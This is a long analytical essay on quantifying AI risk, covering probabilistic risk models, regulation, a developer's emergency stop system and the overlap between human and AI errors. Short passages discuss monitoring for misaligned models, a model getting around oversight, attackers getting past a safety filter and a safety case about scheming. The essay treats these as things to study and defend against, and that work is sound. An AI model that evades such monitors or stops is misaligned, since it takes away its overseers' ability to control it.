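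Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have turned PRA into a spreadsheet for this purpose. Assessors work through four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the means it has to act on the world, and the areas of life it could damage. They write scenarios for each, covering harm from competence as well as from mistakes, and split every scenario into steps, for example

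P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

They then choose a likelihood band, usually a factor of ten wide, and one of six severity levels. The lowest severity level starts at one death and the highest at 500 million. A table converts the likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Suppose there is a 0.1 chance in a given year that someone tries to use a model for an attack, a 0.3 chance that they get past its safety filter, and a 0.02 chance that the attack then kills at least 40,000 people. The product is 0.0006, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and gives a risk level of 5. Wisakanto and colleagues use the 0.3 figure as an example of evidence from red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. But if the attacker gets ten independent tries, each with a 0.3 chance of success, the chance of getting past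 the filter at least once is 0.97. The product rises to 0.0019, which is in the next band, and the risk level rises to 6. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to allow for the number of opportunities, but this is easy to forget when a test report gives a single success rate of 30%.

The bands suit the evidence, since nobody can justify a second decimal place for an attack that has never happened. They work less well for combining scenarios. The spreadsheet reports the highest risk level among the scenarios so that averaging does not hide a serious one. Ten scenarios like the first would have a combined probability of about 0.006, which belongs in the higher band, but the summary would still show a risk level of 5.

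### Scenarios, experts and thresholds

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and compares two other approaches. Jackson and Raman helped develop one, and their co-author Malcolm Murray helped develop the other.

Murray's approach estimates how much damage attackers do without AI, mostly from past incidents, and then how much AI adds. For cyberattacks, the AI can change the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. The figures here are illustrative:

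| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks by each per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of success at the four steps | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Chance that all four succeed | 0.02 | 0.054 |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $52 million |

The number of attackers, the attack rate and the chance of success at each step all rise by 60% or less, but the expected damage rises fivefold. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the experts set each of the six raised figures 20% too high, the result would be about three times the correct value.

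The experts start from the AI's scores on standard hacking tests and judge what each score implies for each step. A computer then draws repeatedly from distributions fitted to their answers to produce a range of outcomes. Because suitable experts are scarce and expensive, Murray's group has also tried using language models as experts. Some workshop participants were uneasy about this, and Jackson and colleagues point out that using a technology to estimate its own risk is circular.

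Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, as early PRAs did, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose the next AI model is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.9 chance of success at each of four steps, or weak, with a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.5, so treating the steps as independent gives a 0.06 chance that all four succeed. The true chance is 0.33, about five times as high. Modelling the correlations is laborious, since ten inputs have 45 pairs.

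Jackson and Raman worked on an approach that uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a set threshold, which would trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack in a year, and that the chance is 0.2% if the safeguards work and 5% if they don't. If the safeguards have a 90% chance of working, the total risk is 0.68% and deployment goes ahead. If they have an 80% chance, the total is 1.16% and deployment stops. The decision therefore depends on the safeguards' chance of working, which few people could estimate to within 10 percentage points.

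These estimates cannot be checked against actual catastrophes because none have occurred. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead, for example by comparing the experts' figure for one step with the results of a trial in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with an AI's help. They also warn that a model covers only the scenarios someone has written down, so many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound is a good reason to stop if it exceeds the threshold, but it cannot show that the actual risk is below the threshold.

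### Where the developer appears

The developer's staff test the model, read the alerts and can switch it off, so their work affects the risk much as a plant's maintenance does. The approaches make little room for it:

| Approach | Developer's staffing and incentives | Developer's review and incident response |
|---|---|---|
| Banded estimates | Not one of the four categories | Guardrails are recorded as assumptions, and an assessor could add a missed review as a step |
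| Scenario models for cyberattacks | Not among the inputs that Jackson and colleagues list | Also not listed, so they could matter only through the attackers' numbers, frequency or success |
| Bayesian networks with thresholds | No variable in Jackson and colleagues' account | Could come under the variables for "mitigating controls" |

The workshop did discuss incentives, but under governance. Jackson and colleagues note that developers have strong commercial reasons to understate their systems' risks, and that a company may face legal trouble if it discloses a danger before fixing it. They conclude that independent bodies should check the models, and that no body should both advise a developer and audit it. The discussion presents the developer's incentives as a reason to distrust an estimate, but nobody has made them a variable that raises or lowers the chance of an accident.

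Wisakanto and colleagues observe that the main AI standards, from the US standards institute NIST and the international body ISO, concentrate on organisational processes and do not quantify risk. The risk models do quantify it, but they include little about the organisation. Nuclear regulators ended up with much the same division. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes "relevant features of the organisation" among the things a developer should set out before assessing any risk, which would at least document them.

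Speakers at the National Academies workshop described many factors that could belong on such a list. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding people for being accident-free can teach them not to report accidents. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School described what keeps staff from voicing concerns, including steep hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent. Melissa Valentine of Stanford and David Bates, also of Harvard, shared Stein's concerns about lost skills and laxer checking. None of them quantified these effects.

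Non-reporting can also distort a risk model's existing figures. Suppose a developer's staff log 30 of the 40 near misses they see in a year, and a new bonus for incident-free quarters then cuts the number logged to 10 a year. A model that learns from the log would lower its estimate by two thirds, although nothing has become safer.

### What European and Californian rules ask for

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice, which they can sign to show compliance, calls for risk modelling and risk estimation using "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code does not define the state of the art, and experts do not agree on what it is.

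California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the assessments along with their safeguards. Jackson and colleagues summarise its definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This is more concrete than the European wording but specifies only the size of the harm. Developers can largely choose their own assessment method, so two companies could reach very different results for similar models and both comply.

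OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic risks as one category. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to models the company uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

In what may be the first test of the Californian law, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model to reach its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), a violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

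In older industries, a risk assessment normally gives the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. NASA, for example, accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission. The engineer in the MIRI essay knew of no major AI developer that had published anything like this figure.

### Thirty-five seconds, after the decision

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, sets out several layers of protection, from sealed test environments during research to monitoring and incident response. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any model running on the company's research computers. Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, an unusually precise figure for a safeguard that depends on people. The system works alongside software that monitors models for misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI built it so that model output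 also stops if the system itself goes down.

The published figure of 35 seconds starts from the decision to stop. Before that, the monitoring has to raise an alert, and if a person makes the decision, somebody has to read the alert, work out whether it is real and have the authority to act. These steps probably take longer than the stop itself, because a dangerous model's output may look ordinary and stopping a large training run by mistake is expensive.

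The separate calculation for time in IDHEAS-ECA shows how much the earlier steps could matter. Suppose that an AI agent will do serious damage ten minutes after the alert. If the stop takes 35 seconds, staff have about 9.4 minutes to give the order. If their decision times are lognormal with a median of four minutes and a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.8 (both illustrative), then

P_t = Φ(−ln(9.4 ÷ 4) ÷ 0.8) = 0.14

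| Change | Chance that the order comes too late |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14 |
| The stop is instantaneous | 0.13 |
| The median decision takes two minutes | 0.03 |
| The median decision takes 15 minutes, as it might at night | 0.72 |

In this example, removing the last 35 seconds would barely reduce the probability, while the night rota could raise it fivefold. If a quarter of the alerts came at night, the average probability would be 0.29, twice the daytime figure.

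A developer could measure the missing time by sending its staff realistic, unannounced test alerts and logging when the order comes. The 3/n bound applies here too. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one order in 100 comes too late would take 299 drills without a late one, or roughly one a day for ten months. The drills would have to fall on nights and weekends as often as real alerts do. They would also have to be hard to tell from real alerts, because staff who recognise a drill may well decide faster than they would in an emergency.

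## Calculating human, organisational and AI failure together, 2023 to 2026

An AI monitor and the employee who reads its alerts are two checks on the same danger, as are an AI control-room adviser and the crew who weigh its advice. If an accident happens only when both checks fail, the risk model must include the probability that they fail together, which nobody can calculate from the AI's failure probability and the human error probability alone. Researchers have tried multiplying the two probabilities with a correction for dependence, building a single causal network, and measuring the person and the AI as a pair.

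### Two checkers

Simply multiplying a person's miss rate by an AI's makes even a mediocre AI look valuable. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, did this in response to a benchmark on which AI models scored no higher than 70% at identifying laboratory hazards. The benchmark's developers had concluded that the models were unsafe for laboratory work. Radpour objected that an AI would work beside a researcher, who also misses hazards. If the researcher finds 80% of hazards and the AI finds 70%, they miss 20% and 30%, and only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% get past both. For a tired researcher on a night shift who finds half of the hazards, the AI cuts the misses from 50% to 15%.

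The calculation holds only if the researcher acts on every correct warning and the two make their mistakes independently. Radpour argues that the mistakes have different causes, since a language model does not get tired or grow used to bad practice, but accepts that correlated errors would be the most dangerous case. THERP's dependence formulas, applied to the human's miss rate of 20%, give an idea of how much correlation could matter:

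| Dependence | Human misses a hazard that the AI has missed | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 6% |
| Low | 24% | 7.2% |
| Moderate | 31% | 9.4% |
| High | 60% | 18% |
| Complete | 100% | 30% |

At complete dependence the researcher finds only the hazards the AI finds, and the pair misses more than the researcher would alone. The AI helps as long as the researcher still catches at least a third of the hazards the AI misses. It helps a tired researcher even at complete dependence, because the pair then misses 30% of hazards and the tired researcher alone misses 50%. In this calculation, using the AI can increase the number of missed hazards only for researchers who miss fewer than the AI does.

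The 30% in the bottom row is possible only if the AI makes the researcher worse, for example because the researcher reads the AI's list first and looks no further. If they work separately, the researcher misses 20% and the AI 30%, so they can't both miss more than 20%. Starting from the researcher's misses and applying the formulas to the AI gives 13% for high dependence and 20% for complete dependence. THERP's formulas were meant for steps in sequence, so the analyst should start with whichever checker works first.

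### Dependence on the same cases

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap between human and AI errors on 3,957 questions of the kind that people overseeing AI have to answer, such as whether a model has lied or an agent's plan is unsafe. They recruited 416 raters online and took a vote of three on each question. The raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 0.375 × 0.347 = 13% expected if their errors were independent.

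These raters were wrong on 63% of the questions that the model got wrong. They had not seen the model's answers, so neither checker could have misled the other. The more likely explanation is that the same questions were hard for both. With a miss rate of 37.5%, THERP's formulas give 46% for moderate dependence and 69% for high, so the observed 63% was closer to high dependence.

Other raters saw the model's three best answers, in random order and with short reasons. They were wrong on 79% of the questions that the model got wrong, which exceeds the level for high dependence. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better where the model was right, so the average alone would not have shown the effect. On one set of unsafe plans, the share that raters failed to recognise rose from 10% to 19%.

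The raters were paid online workers, not trained operators, and Shi and colleagues did not establish that they had assigned people to conditions at random. They also chose tasks that models found hard, which may have increased the overlap. Still, this is much better evidence than an analyst usually has for choosing a dependence level, and it makes zero a poor default. Replacing the person with another AI model would probably not help, because the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a person and a model.

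People who do not notice that their evidence overlaps with the AI's can add a further error. Suppose an operator reads a gauge and is 80% sure that a valve is stuck, and an AI that is right 70% of the time agrees. If their evidence were independent, the odds would be 4 × 2.33 = 9.3 to 1, or 90%. If the AI was reading the same gauge and had no other information, the right figure is still 80%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting loss. According to *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a weak AI can make a person who does this less accurate than they would be alone, and the more its evidence overlaps with the person's, the better the AI has to be before the pair beats the person alone. Both results are mathematical and describe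 an idealised decision-maker.

### When the organisation makes both worse

The same managers often decide how many people check the work, how much time they get, and how well the AI's input data is maintained. Suppose a plant has a bad week one week in five, when it is short of staff, its instruments are overdue for calibration, and both checkers make more errors. Within any given week, their errors are independent.

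| | Share of weeks | Human misses | AI misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 0.8 | 10% | 22.5% | 2.25% |
| Bad weeks | 0.2 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Average | | 20% | 30% | 9% |

The averages are the same 20% and 30% as before, but the joint miss rate is 0.8 × 0.0225 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 9%, which is 1.5 times the 6% from multiplying the averages. Four fifths of the joint misses happen in the bad weeks. The AI's supplier could test it thoroughly and correctly report 30%, and the plant could test its staff and correctly report 20%, but multiplying the two would understate the joint rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting dependence of this size, the plant would need to record both checkers' answers on about 300 hazards.

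The 9% is close to the 9.4% for moderate dependence on THERP's scale, but the two calculations lead to different advice. An analyst with only a dependence level can recommend a better AI or more independent checkers. In the table, halving the AI's misses in every week cuts the joint misses to 4.5%, while eliminating the bad weeks cuts them to 2.25%. If cost-cutting makes two weeks in five bad, the joint figure rises to 16%. The two kinds of dependence can also occur together, and with moderate dependence within each week, the total is 12%, twice the figure for independence.

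Unclear escalation paths and weak change control could be such shared causes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists them among the conditions that affect whether staff detect and contain an AI's technical failures. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes a cause that the AI itself brings about, when managers see it draft a safety analysis in minutes and cut the engineers' time. Siddique's model multiplies the engineers' chance of finding a hazard by a factor for this lost time. If the engineers start from the AI's draft, three more factors apply: the draft frames what counts as a hazard, the engineers spend most of their effort checking what is in it, and they doubt any finding that the AI did not also make.

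If each of the four factors is 0.8, an illustrative figure, an engineer who would normally find 80% of hazards finds 0.8 × 0.8⁴ = 33%. With an AI that misses 30%, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.67 = 20%, no better than the engineer working alone with enough time. If the engineer and the AI work separately and merge their lists afterwards, only the lost-time factor applies, so the engineer finds 64% and the pair misses 0.3 × 0.36 = 11%. Giving the engineer enough time reduces this to 6%. Siddique also considers having the engineer write the first draft and then ask the AI for gaps, which leaves the self-doubt and the lost time but removes the other two factors.

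The model probably includes the right factors, since anchoring and automation bias are both well documented, but the values it gives them are not measurements. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking the AI's findings, but gives no experiment to support that figure. The factors may also overlap, as SPAR-H's do, since an engineer may stick to the draft because time is short.

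*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the same concern about organisations. It reports an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a written argument that a model was safe enough to use, and argues that tests of a model cannot justify deploying it without evidence about the developer's processes and organisation. It also criticises the comparison of AI systems with human employees, partly because the AI systems' errors are more likely to have a common cause.

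### One network for a gas separator

A causal network can directly include periods of poor working conditions. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, tried to put human error, working conditions and what he calls AI failure into one Bayesian network. His example is a vessel that separates gas from liquid. If the inlet valve stops responding, pressure can build up until the vessel explodes. The four defences are the ordinary control system, an operator who responds to the alarm, an automatic shutdown system, and an operator who shuts the process down by hand.

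Chemical engineers often handle such cases with layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of the initial disturbance by the failure probability of each defence. Wen assumes that disturbances are always present, so the frequency is 1, and takes typical values for the defences:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million

The network includes ten causes of equipment failure, such as faults in sensors, valves, power supply and communications. It also includes 15 of the PSFs in the NRC's IDHEAS method, among them staffing, training, teamwork and organisation, and work processes. Each input has a low and a high value. With all the low values, the accident probability is 7.6 in a million, which is 76 times the product of the layers. With all the high values, it is 1.1 in 10,000, or 1,100 times the product.

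Wen published the probability of each outcome, from a near miss to an accident. If the outcomes follow one another in the order he describes, one can work back to the chance that each defence fails once the earlier ones have failed:

| Defence that fails | Multiplied layers | Network, low inputs | Network, high inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Operator's response to the alarm | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
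| Automatic shutdown | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Manual shutdown | 0.01 | 0.0027 | 0.085 |
| Accident | 0.0000001 | 0.0000076 | 0.00011 |

Most of the difference at the low inputs comes from the automatic shutdown, which fails about half the time instead of once in 100. A shared power failure could cause this by disabling the control and shutdown systems together, and representing that shared cause would be a good reason to prefer a network. But two of the defences work better with the high inputs than with the low ones, although no input improved, which is hard to explain except by an error in the network or the printed results.

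A more basic problem with the human inputs is that Wen uses the chance of an error under a condition as the chance that the condition exists. IDHEAS data give a 0.1 chance of error for work in the heat, for example, and Wen uses 0.1 as the chance that it is hot. In the one table of conditional probabilities that he prints, 0.1 is also the chance that heat alone makes the working environment bad. Heat by itself therefore contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, whatever the climate. The contribution should be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 at a plant where it is hot half the time, and 0.001 at one where it is hot one day in 100. Similarly, the error rate of 0.048 for understaffed crews does not measure how often a plant is understaffed, which is the figure a manager could change.

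In this network, organisational factors also affect only the people. The equipment inputs are fixed numbers, so poor maintenance planning can make an operator more likely to miss the alarm but cannot make a sensor more likely to fail. The network therefore could not represent the bad weeks in the table above.

Wen compares these results with a calculation for the equipment alone, which gives a failure probability of 0.000815 in a year. Because the figures with operators are lower, he concludes that people do a great deal to make up for failures of the AI. The comparison does not stand up. For a component with a constant failure rate, the chance that it lasts a year without failing is

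P(no failure) = exp(−rate × 8,760 hours)

The pressure sensor fails 500 times per million hours, about once every 12 weeks. Its chance of lasting the year is exp(−4.38) = 0.0125. Wen's table gives 0.0125 as its chance of failing. The other components have the same reversal:

| Component | Failures per million hours | Printed as the one-year failure probability | Actual one-year failure probability |
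|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 500 | 0.0125 | 0.9875 |
| Controller | 800 | 0.0009 | 0.9991 |
| Control valve | 1,500 | 0.000002 | 0.999998 |

The calculation makes the valve, which fails most often, look like the most reliable part. It multiplies 0.0134 for the control loop by 0.0608 for the shutdown system to get 0.000815. With the correct probabilities the product is almost exactly 1, meaning that without repairs both systems would almost certainly fail at some point in the year. A useful figure would need repair times and test intervals, so that the analyst could estimate how often both systems are out of action at once. Because 0.000815 is wrong, the gap between it and the other results is not evidence about the operators.

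The "AI" in the study is ordinary control equipment. Wen sorts AI in process plants into conventional automation, controllers that learn from data, and systems that could collaborate with people, and models only the first. The network has an input for "model uncertainty", but none for an adviser that gives a convincing wrong diagnosis. He acknowledges that he did not explore learned controllers, that some probabilities came from judgement, and that ranges like his are fit only for comparing options. Given the inputs, even that use seems optimistic. The study is still a useful early attempt, because it shows which numbers a joint model needs and how easily other numbers can be used instead.

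### AI-driven maintenance at Illinois

The most ambitious current project is at the University of Illinois, in the laboratory that simulated the diesel generator's cracked coupling. Alongside that work, Bui and colleagues describe a project, with money from the US National Science Foundation, on nuclear plants that use AI to decide when to repair equipment. The example is a simplified plant whose pipes slowly crack and affect the pumps they connect to. The model has three linked parts:

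- A physics simulation stands in for the real pipes and produces their cracks.
- A "digital twin", a running computer model of the same pipes, uses machine learning to predict how soon they will get worse and recommends maintenance.
- A model of the maintenance staff uses IDHEAS-ECA to estimate how often they make mistakes and how long the work takes.

The results are used in a PRA, a calculation of lost electricity production, and a financial analysis. An analyst could then check whether a maintenance strategy that saves money also raises the chance of core damage.

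The team adds the transparency of the AI and the operators' trust in it to human reliability analysis as PSFs. Bui and colleagues note that existing methods, including IDHEAS, have no such factors. The team plans to get the weights from experiments on a reactor simulator linked to the digital twin, by comparing error rates under different levels of trust and transparency.

Trust will be hard to express as a single weight. Bui and colleagues say that too little trust wastes the benefits of automation, while too much causes new failures through over-reliance. More trust should lower the HEP for ignoring a good recommendation and raise the HEP for following a bad one, so each needs its own weight. The experiments will also need to be fairly large, because detecting a weight of 10 on an HEP of 0.01 takes about 100 runs in each condition, and smaller weights take many more.

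The team trained and checked the AI against equations for cracking pipes, and the simulation that stands in for the real pipes belongs to the same family of fracture models. If real pipes crack in a way those equations leave out, the AI and the simulation may both be wrong in the same way, and the AI will look more accurate than it is. The obvious check would be to compare both with records from real pipes.

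The project's stated aim is to model the organisation alongside people, physics and AI, and the team is reviewing research on trust among managers and regulators as well as operators. But none of the three parts is a model of the organisation. The team could account for management through IDHEAS-ECA's existing factors for staffing and training, or through whether the plant acts on the AI's recommendations. The project had no quantitative risk results by July 2026, so it is too early to tell which approach the team will take.

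A project like this first has to list the ways in which interactions between people and the AI can fail. The method in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) helps to list them but does not give probabilities.

### Measuring the pair

A network needs many numbers that nobody has measured. The alternative is to treat the person and the AI as one unit, give them real cases, and count the failures. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) partly takes this approach. Its READY framework starts from the reliability an organisation requires and looks for the least human review that achieves it.

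They tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In a typical one, the AI reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and states its confidence. Verdicts above a threshold stand, and a clinician reviews the rest. If c is the share of verdicts that stand, a their accuracy, and h the accuracy of the reviewed cases, then

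reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, with a target of 76% reliability. A system passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases needing review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
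| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human work. Sonnet 5's stated confidence is a better guide to when it is wrong, so clinicians spend more of their time on real errors. GLM-5.2 was accurate and would have needed review on only 10.9% of cases, but it failed the test because its estimate of 76.2% was too close to the target and too uncertain. Gemini-3.1-Pro passed only because it sent every case to a clinician.

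For a risk analyst, the weak point is h, because no clinician reviewed anything in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which also means that no amount of review can raise the pair's accuracy above 90%. They acknowledge this, and the last row of the table is a sensible response because a hospital could check its own clinicians against that figure.

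Whether 90% is plausible depends on how often reviewers correct wrong verdicts. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right on roughly 46% of the cases it sent for review. If clinicians keep all the correct verdicts, they must fix about 80% of the wrong ones to reach 90% accuracy on these cases, and about 40% for the system to pass. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw a model's suggestions were right on only 21% of the questions the model got wrong. At that rate, the reviewed cases would be 57% accurate and the pair's reliability would be 75.8%, below the target. The tasks differ, and clinicians should do much better than the online workers in that experiment, so the 75.8% is a warning about the 90% assumption and not an estimate of the pair's reliability.

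Shi and colleagues also tested whether confidence scores could pick the right checker for each question. Always picking correctly between Sonnet and the unassisted raters would have given the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-AI pairings, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the better checker alone. An AI's confidence is least useful when it is confidently wrong, and in READY no clinician sees those cases.

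A full measurement would record, for each case, whether the person was right before seeing the AI's answer, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts cases into the eight resulting combinations. The analyst can then distinguish a person who was right but gave way to the AI from one who was wrong all along. The remedy for the first error is to present the AI's advice differently, and the remedy for the second is training or better evidence. From seven clinical case studies, the paper reports a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it, so the pair loses the advantage of having two checkers.

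READY includes the organisation only through assumptions about the reviewers and their cost. If a hospital halves the time its clinicians have for each review, someone has to lower h by hand and recalculate. READY also deals with much higher failure rates than a PRA does. A target of 76% allows about one wrong result in four, and at a target of 85% every system needed review on more than 90% of its cases.

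### What each approach needs

The two checkers have separate miss rates of 20% and 30%, so their joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, even if the AI has no effect on the person. Research on people and AI often assumes independence. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) relies on this assumption in a proof, but acknowledges that shared failure modes can change the answer substantially. All three approaches supply the missing information about how often both checkers miss the same error.

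| Approach | Data it needs | What it can estimate about the organisation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, with dependence | The AI's failure rate, and the person's failure rate on cases where the AI fails | Nothing, unless the analyst has separate rates for good and bad conditions | Without the second rate, the dependence level is a guess |
| One causal network | How often each condition occurs, and both failure rates under every combination of conditions | The effect of a change, such as fewer bad weeks | Many numbers, mostly from judgement |
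| Measure the pair | Final outcomes on cases with known answers, for one AI version and one group of people | Only the conditions present during the test | Rare failures need very large tests |

Multiplying the AI's miss rate by the rate at which staff miss the same hazards needs the least data, and a company could estimate the second rate by planting errors, as Stein proposes. If staff miss 31 of 100 planted hazards that the AI is known to miss, the estimate is accurate to within about nine percentage points. If the AI misses 30% of hazards, the joint failure rate of 9.4% is then accurate to within about three points. That would rule out, or nearly rule out, both independence, which would give a lower joint rate, and high dependence, which would give a higher one.

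The network for the bad weeks needs five numbers, which are the share of bad weeks and the two checkers' miss rates in each kind of week. With six two-valued conditions, each checker needs 64 probabilities, as in MACHINE, and the frequencies of the six conditions bring the total to 134. The miss rates for the worst conditions matter most and are the hardest to get. Measuring the human's 60% miss rate to within ten percentage points takes about 90 hazards in bad weeks, or about 450 in total if the company tests at random times. The frequencies have to come from records of ordinary weeks, which companies seldom keep.

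Measuring the person and the AI together removes the need to estimate dependence between them, because the result already includes any effect they have on each other. But ruling out rare failures takes thousands of cases, as it does for an AI alone, and a person has to work through each one. The result also applies only to the conditions the company tested. A pair that missed 9% when one week in five was bad would miss 16% if two weeks in five were bad, and the earlier test would not predict the increase.

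The approaches can use the same data. Suppose the company plants identical hazards in ordinary and short-staffed weeks and records all eight combinations of right and wrong answers. The counts give the joint failure rate directly, the dependence within each kind of week, and the rates used in the network. The company would need about 26 hazards in each kind of week to detect differences as large as those in the table of weeks, and fewer to detect the difference in the human's rate alone. If the human's miss rate rose only from 20% to 30% in short-staffed weeks, it would need about 290 in each.
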